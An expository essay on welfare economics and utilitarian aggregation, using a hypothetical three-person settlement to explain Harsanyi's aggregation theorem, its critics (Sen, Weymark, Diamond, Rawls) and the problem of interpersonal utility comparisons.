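# Adding up what people want: whether claims about collective welfare are coherent

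## What it means to add up what people want

A collective welfare claim attributes a good, a preference or a goal to a group of people as a whole. Examples are "this policy maximises utility", "society prefers the bypass" and "humanity wants to survive". Such claims appear in everyday politics and are central to welfare economics, which ranks policies by their effects on people's welfare, and to utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The people in the group rarely all want the same thing, which raises the question of what could make such a claim true.

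The three residents of a hypothetical settlement, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have to decide its future. They can Continue as they are, Merge with a neighbouring settlement, or Disband. Ana ranks Continue first, Merge second and Disband third. Ben ranks Merge first, Disband second and Continue third. Chloe ranks Disband first, Continue second and Merge third. An onlooker who hears these rankings says that the settlement wants to merge.

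### Better off, preferring, aiming

The onlooker might mean that the settlement would be better off merged, that the residents, taken together, prefer merging, or that the settlement as an organisation has merging as its goal. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another.

To show that the settlement would be better off, we need to know how well life would go for each resident and how the good of the group depends on the good of its members. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, sets out four views of that dependence. On a reductive view, a group's well-being is a mathematical function of only its members' well-being. On an independent view, it has nothing directly to do with theirs, so a company's well-being might consist in its profits and market share. A partial view combines the two. An eliminativist view holds that groups have no well-being and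 that talk of it is shorthand, which Wiland finds plausible for a crowd waiting outside a Walmart. He doesn't choose among the views and suspects that the answer varies with the kind of group.

The choice matters for the settlement because Disband would end it. Someone who thinks a settlement does well by surviving must count that as a disaster, even if all three residents lived better lives elsewhere. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* draws the same distinction for animals, since benefiting a species could mean helping it survive or raising the total welfare of its members.

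Even a reductive view doesn't settle which function to use. Wiland takes two warnings from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Adding ranks a vast population of people who are each barely well off above a billion who are extremely well off. Averaging can rank 99 unhappy people and one extraordinarily happy George above 100 people who are all doing moderately well. The settlement is an easier case because the same three people exist whatever they decide, so adding and averaging give the same ranking.

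A claim about what the residents prefer needs different support, namely their rankings and a rule for combining them. The philosopher Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), uses the term "aggregate attitude" for a summary of individual attitudes produced by such a rule. He argues that there is no fact about a group's aggregate attitude apart from the rule, and that an observer can construct an aggregate attitude for people who share nothing but a year of birth. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, finds that statements about what a group believes leave other things unspecified. "Russia" may mean all Russians or a handful of diplomats. A speaker may be counting people's conclusions or the reasons behind them, and may be using any of several thresholds for how many must agree. Pettigrew writes about belief, but reports of a group's preferences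 leave the same things unspecified.

For the settlement to have merging as its goal, it must be the sort of thing that can have goals. List calls the attitudes of such a group "corporate", and reserves them for groups organised so as to form beliefs and aims and to act on them. He counts courts, companies and states as likely examples, and the people who happen to be in Times Square as a clear non-example. A settlement with a council that takes decisions and carries them out might qualify. Three households that happen to share a valley would not, however well their wishes agreed. (List also recognises "common" attitudes, which every member holds and knows the others to hold. Ana, Ben and Chloe have no common favourite.)

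### From rankings to numbers

Most theories of collective welfare concern the first two claims and begin by expressing individual preferences in a form one can calculate with. Ana's ranking of Continue over Merge over Disband is a preference ordering, which lists options from best to worst without showing how much better one is than the next. A utility is a number given to each option, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Ana's utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1.

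Gambles can fix the numbers more precisely. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from a person's choices between lotteries, if those choices meet certain consistency conditions. Suppose Ana can choose between Merge for certain and a lottery that yields Continue with some probability and Disband otherwise, and she is indifferent when the chance of Continue is 60 per cent. If we set Continue at 1 and Disband at 0, Merge must get 0.6, because that is the expected value of a lottery she thinks is equally good. These numbers are her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

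The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary choices, though. As Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, if a function *u* represents a person's preferences between lotteries, then so does any rescaling of it, *au* + *b*, where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number. Ana's 1, 0.6 and 0 could just as well be 2, 1.2 and 0, or 101, 100.6 and 100, just as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between gaps, so the step from Disband up to Merge is one and a half times the step from Merge up to Continue on all these scales.

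None of these numbers yet measures well-being, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. Ben might prefer Merge because it would help the struggling neighbours, even though he expects it to make his own life slightly worse. Whether preferences and well-being can differ in this way depends on what well-being is. An overview from the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, lists several theories. One says that well-being consists in having one's desires or preferences met. Others say that it consists in happiness, in satisfaction with one's life, or in a list of goods such as knowledge, love and friendship. The gambles raise a separate worry, because Ana's 0.6 might partly reflect a dislike of risk, in which case it need not measure how much good Merge would do her. Greaves traces a long dispute over whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures amounts of well-being,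 and argues that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to one definite scale against which this utility could be checked.

The Pareto principle, a widely used condition on collective rankings, doesn't require any numbers. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place that option higher. Suppose a fourth plan is to abandon the site overnight and leave everything behind, and all three residents think it worse than Disband. Then it must also rank below Disband for the settlement. Under a stronger version of the principle, an option is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Neither version helps with the original three options, because in every pair one resident prefers the option that the other two rank lower.

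### The sum and its missing unit

Adding utilities seems to give an answer where the Pareto principle gives none. Suppose gambles like Ana's yield the following utilities, with each resident's favourite option set at 1 and least favourite at 0.

| | Continue | Merge | Disband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Chloe | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.4 | **1.6** | 1.3 |
| Sum with Ana's numbers doubled | **2.4** | 2.2 | 1.3 |
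| Sum with Chloe's numbers doubled | 1.8 | 1.6 | **2.3** |

Merge has the highest total, 1.6. But Continue wins if we double Ana's numbers, and Disband wins if we double Chloe's instead. Doubling only rescales the numbers, so Ana and Chloe would still make the same choices as before, including choices between gambles. Multiplying Ana's numbers by any factor above 1.5 is enough to make Continue win, and any factor above 1.3 for Chloe's is enough to make Disband win.

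The residents' rankings alone don't favor any option, because each option is one resident's first choice, another's second and another's last. The difference between the totals of 1.6 and 1.4 therefore comes from the sizes of the numbers, and each person's choices determine those sizes only on that person's own scale.

The settlement's totals are meaningless because there is no way to convert one resident's scale into another's, not because the residents disagree. A shop's costs offset its takings, but the two can be added because both are in pounds. Figures in pounds, yen and pesos can't be added without an exchange rate, even if every figure is a profit. Disagreement does make a conversion between the residents' scales necessary. If all three had preferred Merge to Disband, Merge would have the higher total however one stretched their scales.

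The choice of zero point, by contrast, doesn't affect the ranking. Adding 5 to all of Ana's numbers raises every total by 5 and leaves Merge in front. The ranking depends on the size of gains and losses. In a move from Continue to Merge, Ben gains 1 while Ana and Chloe each lose 0.4, and Merge comes out ahead because 1 is more than 0.8. This relies on an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more, or is better off, than another. The three residents' choices, taken one by one, neither support nor refute that judgement. Even giving everybody the same range from 0 to 1 involves such a comparison, because it treats the distance between best and worst as equal for Ana, who might be about to lose her home, and for Ben, who might only be facing a longer walk to work. It is one of several ways to fix a common unit, and all of them need a defence.

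Some philosophers doubt that a common unit would be enough for literal addition. We can add lengths because we can lay two rods end to end and measure the result. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) considers several possible counterparts for well-being, including joining segments within a life and placing whole lives side by side or one after another. He finds that each would commit us to highly controversial claims about what is good. He does not call those claims unacceptable, but he thinks they are too contested for us to assume that a sum exists. Ranking the settlement's three options may require less, since it needs only a way to weigh Ben's gain against what Ana and Chloe lose.

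### Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick

The classic statement of the additive view comes from Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), which describes the community as "a fictitious body" composed of its members. Bentham held that the community's interest, when the phrase means anything, is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". In Wiland's classification this is a reductive view, and a modest one, since Bentham gives the community no wants or life of its own. The quantities to add are pleasures and pains, because for Bentham something is in a person's interest when it adds to the total of their pleasures or reduces the total of their pains.

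Adding up well-being needs its own justification, because a rule could depend only on individual well-being and still give extra weight to gains for the worse off. Bentham thought his basic principle could not be proved, because whatever people use to prove everything else cannot itself have a proof. Greaves finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify summing in particular. The economist John Harsanyi set out to fill this gap in the 1950s with a theorem about rational choice under risk.

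John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that because each person desires their own happiness, each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is "therefore, a good to the aggregate of all persons". Critics have long charged him with the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of every part must be true of the whole. In the settlement, for example, each of the three residents has a favourite option, but it does not follow that the three of them together have one.

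Mill's claim was more modest than his critics supposed, or at least it became so. In a letter to Henry Jones of 13 June 1868 (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVI*), he denied having meant that every person's happiness is a good to every other person. He meant only that since A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, "the sum of all these goods must be a good". This drops the most implausible reading but leaves two steps unargued. The original premise was that A's happiness is good *to A*, but in the letter he treats it as good without qualification. And even if the sum is a good, Ana and Chloe still need a reason to count a larger sum as better when they are the ones made worse off.

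Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, found a different gap in Mill's argument from what people desire to what is desirable. If Ana desires her own happiness, Ben his and Chloe hers, each desires a different part of the general happiness and, as far as the argument shows, nobody desires the whole. Sidgwick added that an aggregate of individuals cannot have a desire that none of them has. On his account, then, we cannot establish that the general happiness is good by finding a collective desire for it.

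Sidgwick filled the gap with a principle he took to be self-evident. He argued that we construct a person's good on the whole by comparing and combining the goods of different moments, and that a smaller good now is not preferable to a greater one later. We form the notion of a universal good in the same way, by combining the goods of all individuals. One person's good then matters exactly as much as anyone else's from what Sidgwick called "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to come about in one case than the other. He held that a rational being ought to aim at good generally and not merely at a part of it.

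A doubter will want to challenge the analogy with a single life. When Ana puts up with a bad year for the sake of a better decade, the person who bears the loss also gets the benefit. If the settlement merges, Ana and Chloe lose and Ben gains. Sidgwick saw this difficulty himself, and called the relation between rational self-interest and rational benevolence the profoundest problem of ethics. His principle also presupposes that goods come in comparable amounts. Giving Ana's good and Chloe's the same importance has no definite result until someone has worked out how much of one equals how much of the other.

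## The theorem that makes collective welfare a weighted sum

In 1955, Harsanyi proved that collective utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if three conditions hold: each person's preferences between gambles satisfy expected utility theory, the collective ranking of gambles does too, and that ranking obeys the Pareto principle for gambles. None of these conditions refers to a sum. Economists call the result the aggregation theorem. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) regard Harsanyi's case for summing as perhaps the most important advance in twentieth-century ethics.

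Harsanyi meant the collective ranking to represent the moral judgements of one person thinking about society as a whole. The philosopher John Broome, who did much to make the theorem known, instead takes the ranking to be of what is better and worse overall, as do Greaves, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. On either reading, the ranking need not be anything a society has or feels, so the theorem bears on whether the settlement would be better off merged, not on whether it wants to merge.

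### From the premises to the sum

A ranking of gambles satisfies expected utility theory when we can give each outcome a number so that better gambles always have a higher probability-weighted average. Apart from some rules for simplifying compound gambles, four conditions on the ranking are enough to guarantee this. It must compare every pair of gambles. It must be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. It must not treat any outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. And it must satisfy independence, which means that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third gamble.

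The Pareto principle for gambles is the stronger version of the principle applied to gambles. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Philosophers call this the ex ante Pareto principle because it concerns people's prospects before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

For two people, Ana and Ben, the version of the proof that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give needs only school algebra. Suppose Ana's expected utility is the same in two situations, and so is Ben's. Then both are indifferent between them, so by the Pareto principle the situations are equally good overall. Collective utility therefore depends only on Ana's utility, *a*, and Ben's utility, *b*, and we can write it as *f*(*a*, *b*). Since zero points are arbitrary, we can pick an outcome and set Ana's, Ben's and the collective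 utility all to 0 there.

Now compare two tosses of a fair coin. In the first toss, heads gives Ana *a* and Ben 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Ben *b*. In the second, heads gives Ana *a* and Ben *b* together, and tails gives both of them 0. Ana's expected utility is *a*/2 in both tosses, and Ben's is *b*/2, so the tosses are equally good overall. But the collective ranking also satisfies expected utility theory, which makes the first toss worth half of *f*(*a*, 0) plus half of *f*(0, *b*), and the second worth half of *f*(*a*, *b*). Doubling both sides gives

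*f*(*a*, *b*) = *f*(*a*, 0) + *f*(0, *b*).

It remains to show that each part is a straight-line function. If Ana's utility is 0.6 and Ben's is 0, Ana's situation is as good for her as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of utility 1 and a 40 per cent chance of utility 0. Ben's utility is 0 either way, so the situation and the gamble are equally good overall, and *f*(0.6, 0) must be 0.6 times *f*(1, 0). The same reasoning works for other numbers and for Ben. If we write *m* for *f*(1, 0) and *n* for *f*(0, 1), collective utility is *ma* + *nb*, a weighted sum that gains a term for each additional person.

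The proof uses outcomes in which Ana gains while Ben stays at 0, and the reverse. Harsanyi assumed in his proof that outcomes could be freely recombined in this way, but he didn't state the assumption until 1992. Other proofs don't need this assumption, but without it several sets of weights may fit the same collective ranking. In the settlement from the previous section, for example, weights of 1, 1 and 1 for Ana, Ben and Chloe give Continue, Merge and Disband totals of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.3. Weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 2.1 raise every total by 1.34, so they rank all gambles among the three options in the same way.

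The theorem rules out very little when the settlement's only options are Continue, Merge and Disband. Any shift of probability among them that helps one resident hurts another, so the Pareto principle never applies. Every collective ranking of these gambles that satisfies expected utility theory, even one that puts Disband first, is a weighted sum of the residents' utilities with positive weights. The premises start to exclude such rankings only when we add options that affect the residents more separately, such as repairing Ana's roof and changing nothing else.

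### The weights

If we double Ana's utilities and halve her weight, the weighted sum stays the same. We can therefore always choose units that make every weight equal to 1, so an "unweighted" sum of these utilities has no special meaning. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about a generalised version of the theorem, which cannot guarantee equal weights unless we attach meaning to the size of each person's scale. Harsanyi's original version did not even guarantee positive weights, because it used only the part of the Pareto principle that covers unanimous indifference. The stronger principle above makes all the weights positive.

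Classical utilitarianism, by contrast, counts everybody equally. Sen, an economist and persistent critic of Harsanyi, therefore wanted weights that do not depend on people's preferences. Harsanyi took one set of preferences as given, so his premises allow an observer to give Ana a weight of 1 as things are and 3 if she came to like the neighbours. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) partly meets Sen's demand by proving a version of the theorem that yields a single set of weights for all possible sets of individual utilities. This version adds the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities from those two. Making the weights equal still requires some assumption that treats people symmetrically. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds axioms to Harsanyi's theorem to determine the weights.

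Harsanyi thought that an observer's ranking already implies comparisons between people. Someone whose choices are rational acts as if they assigned probabilities to events, even with little evidence, and he argued that a rational and impartial observer similarly acts as if they compared one person's gains with another's. Broome held that the theorem presupposes such comparisons, and Richard Jeffrey held that they can be derived from a social ranking that we already judge to be fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with neither. Harsanyi's analogy lets us detect an observer's exchange rate between people's utilities, but not justify it. If an observer ranks all gambles over a rich enough set of options, we can work out how much of Ana's utility the observer would give up for a unit of Ben's, but a second observer can satisfy the same premises with a different rate.

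### Are the utilities amounts of well-being?

Sen and another economist, John Weymark, accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Suppose we can measure Ana's and Ben's well-being on a common scale, and each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. In one outcome, Ana's well-being is 0 and Ben's is 9. In another, both are at 4. A utilitarian prefers the unequal outcome because its total well-being is 9 rather than 8. But total utility is higher in the equal outcome, at 4 (2 + 2) rather than 3 (0 + 3). Harsanyi's premises can all hold here, with equal weights, while utilitarianism is false. Ranking these outcomes by total utility is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is.

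Weymark added that even the weighted-sum form depends on a convention. A person's preferences between gambles are only a ranking. Squaring each person's expected utility would preserve that person's ranking, as long as no utility is negative, but collective utility would no longer be a weighted sum of the individual figures once they were squared.

Harsanyi regarded all this as a quarrel over words. If Sen agreed that policy should maximise a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, Harsanyi thought, then refusing to call these utilities welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's point and was right not to, because, she argues, "well-being" had no single definite scale before decision theory. She compares well-being to the size of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger, but "twice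 as big" could mean twice the side, face area or volume, and ordinary talk about size doesn't settle which. From ordinary talk about well-being we can likewise learn what is better for Ana, and that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but not whether to measure well-being on a utility scale or on the square of that scale.

On this account, Harsanyi made a vague term precise, as a physicist does by deciding that "mass" will mean rest mass. Greaves also considers other ways to fix the scale, such as counting the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness, or using a physical quantity like the firing rate of some type of neuron, if happiness turned out to depend on it. She argues tentatively that the scale based on gambles fits ordinary usage better, because it has a built-in connection with how much a change matters to a person, whereas a count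 of brain states need not. She defends only the shape of each person's scale, and concedes that without equal weights Harsanyi has established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Broome reaches a similar conclusion. He doubts that our intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another is clear enough for utilitarianism. Harsanyi's argument needs a further principle, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. According to this hypothesis, one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. If we already had a fixed scale of well-being, this would be hard to believe at first sight, because a fair coin toss between doubling your well-being and losing all of it would be just as good as keeping what you have. Broome suggests using the hypothesis to define amounts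 of well-being where we previously had only an order. He makes no grand claim for the theorem, and Mongin quotes his remark that it would be "remarkable if a formal argument could establish a moral theory". In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) granted that Broome and Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he found in it no compelling moral reason to treat differences in utility as amounts of anything.

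Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, tried to answer Sen while accepting his assumption that there is an independent scale of well-being. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being and extends this ranking to gambles in line with Harsanyi's premises. Collective utility must then rise whenever total well-being rises, and by Harsanyi's theorem it must also be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Utilities that are square roots of well-being can't satisfy both requirements. Well-being levels of 0 and 16 have the same total as levels of 8 and 8, but their square roots add up to 4 and about 5.7 respectively. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, under fairly mild conditions, each person's utility must be a rescaling of their well-being.

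This shows that classical utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's premises can't also accept the square-root example. It gives prioritarians no reason to become utilitarians, and Fleurbaey and Mongin don't claim that it does. Greaves objects that they assume the point in dispute, that well-being has a definite scale that does not come from gambles. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) contains a related result about a scale that Franz Alt constructed in the 1930s by comparing changes, such as whether going from Disband to Merge is a bigger improvement than going from Merge to Continue. If Harsanyi's theorem and a parallel theorem for Alt's scale both hold, Alt's scale coincides with Harsanyi's, because at least one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks.

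Greaves's reply seems to me to clear Harsanyi of a mistake at some cost to the phrase "total well-being".

On the older reading, someone who prefers 4 and 4 to 0 and 9 picks the smaller total, 8 instead of 9. If the square roots of these numbers are the amounts of well-being, the same person picks the larger total, 4 instead of 3. The ranking is the same on both readings. We need to know which gambles are good for a person before we can tell whether maximising well-being favours the worse off.

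The theorem does constrain that answer, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out. Compare a coin toss that leaves Ana at 9 or 0 with a certain 4. If her utility equals her well-being, the toss is better for her, with an expected utility of 4.5 against 4. If her utility is the square root of her well-being, the certain 4 is better, with a utility of 2 against an expected 1.5. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises and treats people alike has to be as cautious about risks within one life as they are averse to inequality between lives.

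### Fairness before and after the gamble

The economist Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to the premise that the collective ranking satisfies expected utility theory. In his example, two people have equal claims to one indivisible good. Suppose the good is a dose of medicine that gives Ana or Ben a utility of 1, while whoever goes without has 0. Giving the dose to Ana produces a sum of 1, and tossing a coin for it produces an expected sum of 1, so the two options tie. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a chance.

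Diamond's preference conflicts with independence. If it is equally good for Ana or Ben to have the dose, swapping one result for the other in a gamble doesn't make the gamble better or worse. A half chance of each must then be as good as Ana having the dose for certain. Diamond accepted this reasoning for individuals, who may care only about how things end up, but not for a society, which can also care about how it chooses.

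Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article, asking in its title whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He thought they had none, and that people deciding for others should, if anything, meet higher standards of rationality than in their private affairs. A utilitarian can add that coin tosses often prevent favouritism and resentment, and that the sum already counts these effects. But this doesn't answer Diamond's objection, because his judgement is meant to hold even when the toss has no such effects.

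Diamond's ranking also creates a difficulty after the coin lands. If Ana wins, giving her the dose is now a sure thing, which the ranking places below another toss. The natural reply is that Ben has already had his chance. This reply makes the value of Ana's having the dose depend on how she got it, so Broome includes that history in the outcome. "Ana gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Ana gets the dose because someone picked her" are then different outcomes, and the second is worse for Ben because it treats him unfairly. The toss therefore has the higher sum, and independence still holds.

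Broome's solution raises three problems. First, Ben's utility has to include being treated fairly, which many people would not count as part of how well his life goes. Second, the proof assumes that any outcomes can be combined in a lottery, but an outcome that includes "after a fair toss" cannot result from a procedure without a toss. Third, if we may describe outcomes more finely whenever independence seems to fail, the premise excludes nothing unless we limit which differences count.

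Other critics keep expected utility theory for the collective ranking but reject the Pareto principle for gambles. In one of the proof's two coin tosses, either Ana or Ben benefits but never both. In the other, they benefit together or not at all. Each person has the same chance of benefiting in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the toss that keeps Ana and Ben level, and will therefore reject this step of the proof.

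The disagreement is over whether to judge people's prospects before the gamble or their situations after it. Suppose a gamble is as good for a person as the well-being they can expect from it, and a coin toss will put either Ana or Ben at 9 and the other at 0. Before the toss, the gamble is worth 4.5 to each of them, which is more than a certain 4, so the Pareto principle favours it. Yet an observer who gives priority to the worse off prefers 4 and 4 to either result of the toss. So the observer already knows which option they would choose if they could see how the coin will land. Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argued in a 2013 chapter that we should decide as we would with full information. Greaves cites the chapter among the serious doubts about the premise. A defender of the Pareto principle can reply that choosing the certain 4 makes both people's prospects worse and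 can't be justified to either of them in terms of their own interests.

These critics also disagree with Diamond. Judged only by its results, his coin toss achieves nothing, since one person still ends up with the medicine and the other without. Diamond gives up independence to respect equal chances, whereas outcome egalitarians care about equal results and reject the Pareto principle instead. Rejecting either assumption avoids the weighted sum, but no single intuition about fairness supports rejecting both.

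*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) weakens the Pareto principle so that the collective ranking can go against people's unanimous judgement, but only by a small amount, at most ε, on the collective utility scale. It proves that collective utility then never differs from some weighted sum by more than ε/2. In the case where Ana and Ben judge their own gambles by expected well-being between 0 and 9 and the observer adds up square roots, the observer's scale runs from 0 to 6. The worst clash with a unanimous judgement is 1.5, so the nearest weighted sum is never more than 0.75 away. The observer still prefers 4 and 4 to 0 and 9, while that weighted sum ranks them the other way round. The theorem guarantees that the two rankings agree when options differ greatly in collective utility, but not when they are close.

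Recent work also relaxes the assumption that people can compare every pair of gambles. Chloe might have no settled view on whether a small chance of Disband is worth a large chance of Merge. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) represents each such person by several utility functions instead of one, and identifies rules that preserve natural forms of unanimity that earlier rules for such people missed. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that, for one broad class of incomplete preferences, the Pareto principle still leads to a weighted sum of utilities if those preferences are diverse enough. The weighted sum therefore doesn't require everyone to have complete preferences, though a collective ranking with several utility functions may leave some options unranked. Differing beliefs about the facts cause much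 more trouble than incomplete preferences do.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Harsanyi first published a separate argument for the sum in 1953. In it, an observer has to rank the settlement's options with a one in three chance each of turning out to be Ana, Ben or Chloe, taking on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi held that preferences formed in this position are moral judgements, because the equal chances give nobody's interests special treatment. His impartial observer theorem also assumes that the observer satisfies expected utility theory and, when imagining life as Ana, ranks gambles by how good they are for Ana. Harsanyi called this second assumption the principle of acceptance. The value of an option is then the average of the three people's utilities, measured on the observer's scale.

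Placing them there takes more than the residents' own preferences. Suppose the observer rates being Ana at 0.1 if the settlement disbands and she loses her home, and at 0.9 if it continues. The observer rates being Ben at 0.6 if the settlement continues and 0.8 if it merges, because only a shorter walk to work is at stake for him. The gap between best and worst is 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben, and these gaps are their weights. In a move from Continue to Merge, Ana loses 0.4 on her own scale, which is 0.32 on the observer's, while Ben gains only 0.2 on the observer's. Merge therefore loses its lead even before we count Chloe's loss. The principle of acceptance requires the observer to share Ana's tastes while imagining her life, but it doesn't determine how being Ana compares with being Ben.

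Harsanyi thought this argument revealed more about the nature of morality, but that the aggregation theorem had the advantage of "much weaker – almost trivial – philosophical assumptions". Both arguments face Sen's objection, because both produce a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Diamond's objection also applies here. An observer with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben has a one in two chance of getting the medicine whether it is given to Ana or a coin toss decides who gets it, so the toss makes no difference to the observer.

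The philosopher John Rawls made a similar device famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His parties choose principles for their society's basic institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will occupy. Rawls argued that they would follow the maximin rule and choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. If two people could have well-being levels of either 0 and 9 or 4 and 4, maximin selects the equal outcome, and so does Harsanyi's observer if utility is the square root of well-being. If the unequal outcome is instead 3 and 100, its square roots add up to about 11.7, compared with 4 for the equal outcome, so the observer switches to the unequal one. Maximin still selects the equal outcome, however much the better-off person would gain from the unequal one.

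In another reply of 1975, Harsanyi objected that a person who followed maximin would turn down a far better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way. Rawls, however, thought the rule suited a unique choice, not everyday decisions. The parties to that choice have no basis for probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and could otherwise end up in a position they could not accept. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Rawls's case against probabilities spurious. They have a point, because Harsanyi stipulates equal chances to represent impartiality and doesn't need evidence for them. But Rawls can reply that he leaves probabilities out for the same reason. The dispute is then over which imaginary choice best represents impartiality, and expected utility theory can't settle that. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) presents both proposals as claims about what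 everyone would agree to, and notes that critics have asked how anyone could know that all free and rational people would accept either.

The proposals also require different comparisons between people. Harsanyi's observer needs to know how large Ana's loss is relative to Ben's gain. Maximin, if we apply it to well-being (Rawls himself used goods such as income, rights and opportunities), requires only that we know who is worst off. But we can't learn even that from the residents' separate preferences, including their preferences between gambles. Continue is the worst option for Ben, Merge for Chloe and Disband for Ana, so to apply maximin we would have to know which of the three would be least badly off in their own worst case.

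## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Harsanyi's observer and a follower of maximin both have to compare one person's position with another's. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins argued that economics has no scientific way to do this. He was criticising a popular argument for redistribution, which held that people gain less from an extra pound the more pounds they have, so moving a pound from the rich to the poor should increase total satisfaction. Robbins accepted the premise as a claim about one person at different incomes, because we can observe what Ana will give up for a pound when she has ten and when she has a hundred. But the conclusion compares what a pound does for Ana with what it does for Ben. We can't learn that from their choices, and neither of them can look inside the other's mind. Robbins concluded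 that anyone who makes the comparison is making a value judgement.

In a 1938 article, Robbins retold a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's principle to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with this answer, but he could think of no observation that would refute it. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction in policy, but denied that anyone had discovered that they were.

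An untestable comparison isn't obviously a value judgement. The Brahmin seems to be making a factual claim about two minds, and a factual claim doesn't become a moral one because nobody can check it. Harsanyi also thought that Robbins asked for too much proof. We can't observe anyone else's pain, yet we believe in it because other people resemble us in body and behaviour. Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if two people behave alike in every observable respect, it is bad scientific method to suppose that one secretly feels ten times as much. This is a good answer to the Brahmin, but it helps less with Ana and Ben, who want different things and behave differently.

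Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, assume that some comparisons between people's well-being are true. For example, someone who donates five dollars for mosquito nets loses far less than a child can expect to gain, which is why the donor gives. They find any theory of well-being that denies such facts implausible. The theories most at risk are those that equate well-being with satisfied preferences, because they start with only a separate ranking for each person, whereas a hedonist can at least hope to compare brain states.

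In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to avoid comparing different people's utilities. They proposed asking only whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still be better off. But Greaves and Lederman point out that if nobody pays the compensation, calling the policy an improvement amounts to assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone.

### Levels and differences

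The claim that Ana is better off under Merge than Chloe is under Continue compares levels of well-being, while the claim that Ben gains more from Merge than Ana loses compares differences. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) describes a standard way to find out which comparisons a rule relies on. We list the rescalings that we think leave the facts about well-being unchanged, and require the collective ranking to stay the same under all of them. In the table below, stretching a person's utilities means multiplying them by a positive number, and shifting them means adding a constant.

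| Rescalings that leave the facts unchanged | Comparisons between people that survive | A rule that can use them |
|---|---|---|
| A separate stretch and shift for each person | None | Copy one fixed person's ranking |
| The same stretch for everyone, a separate shift for each | Differences | Sum |
| Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Levels | Maximin |
| The same stretch and the same shift for everyone | Levels and differences | Sum or maximin |

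In the settlement's figures, Ana has 0.6 under Merge and Chloe has 0.4 under Continue. Adding 1 to all of Chloe's numbers makes hers the higher of the two, but it doesn't change the order of the totals, which doesn't depend on anyone's zero point. Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the order either, because it scales all gains and losses equally. Comparing totals therefore requires only that differences in utility be comparable between people, so we can know that Merge has the highest total without knowing who is worst off.

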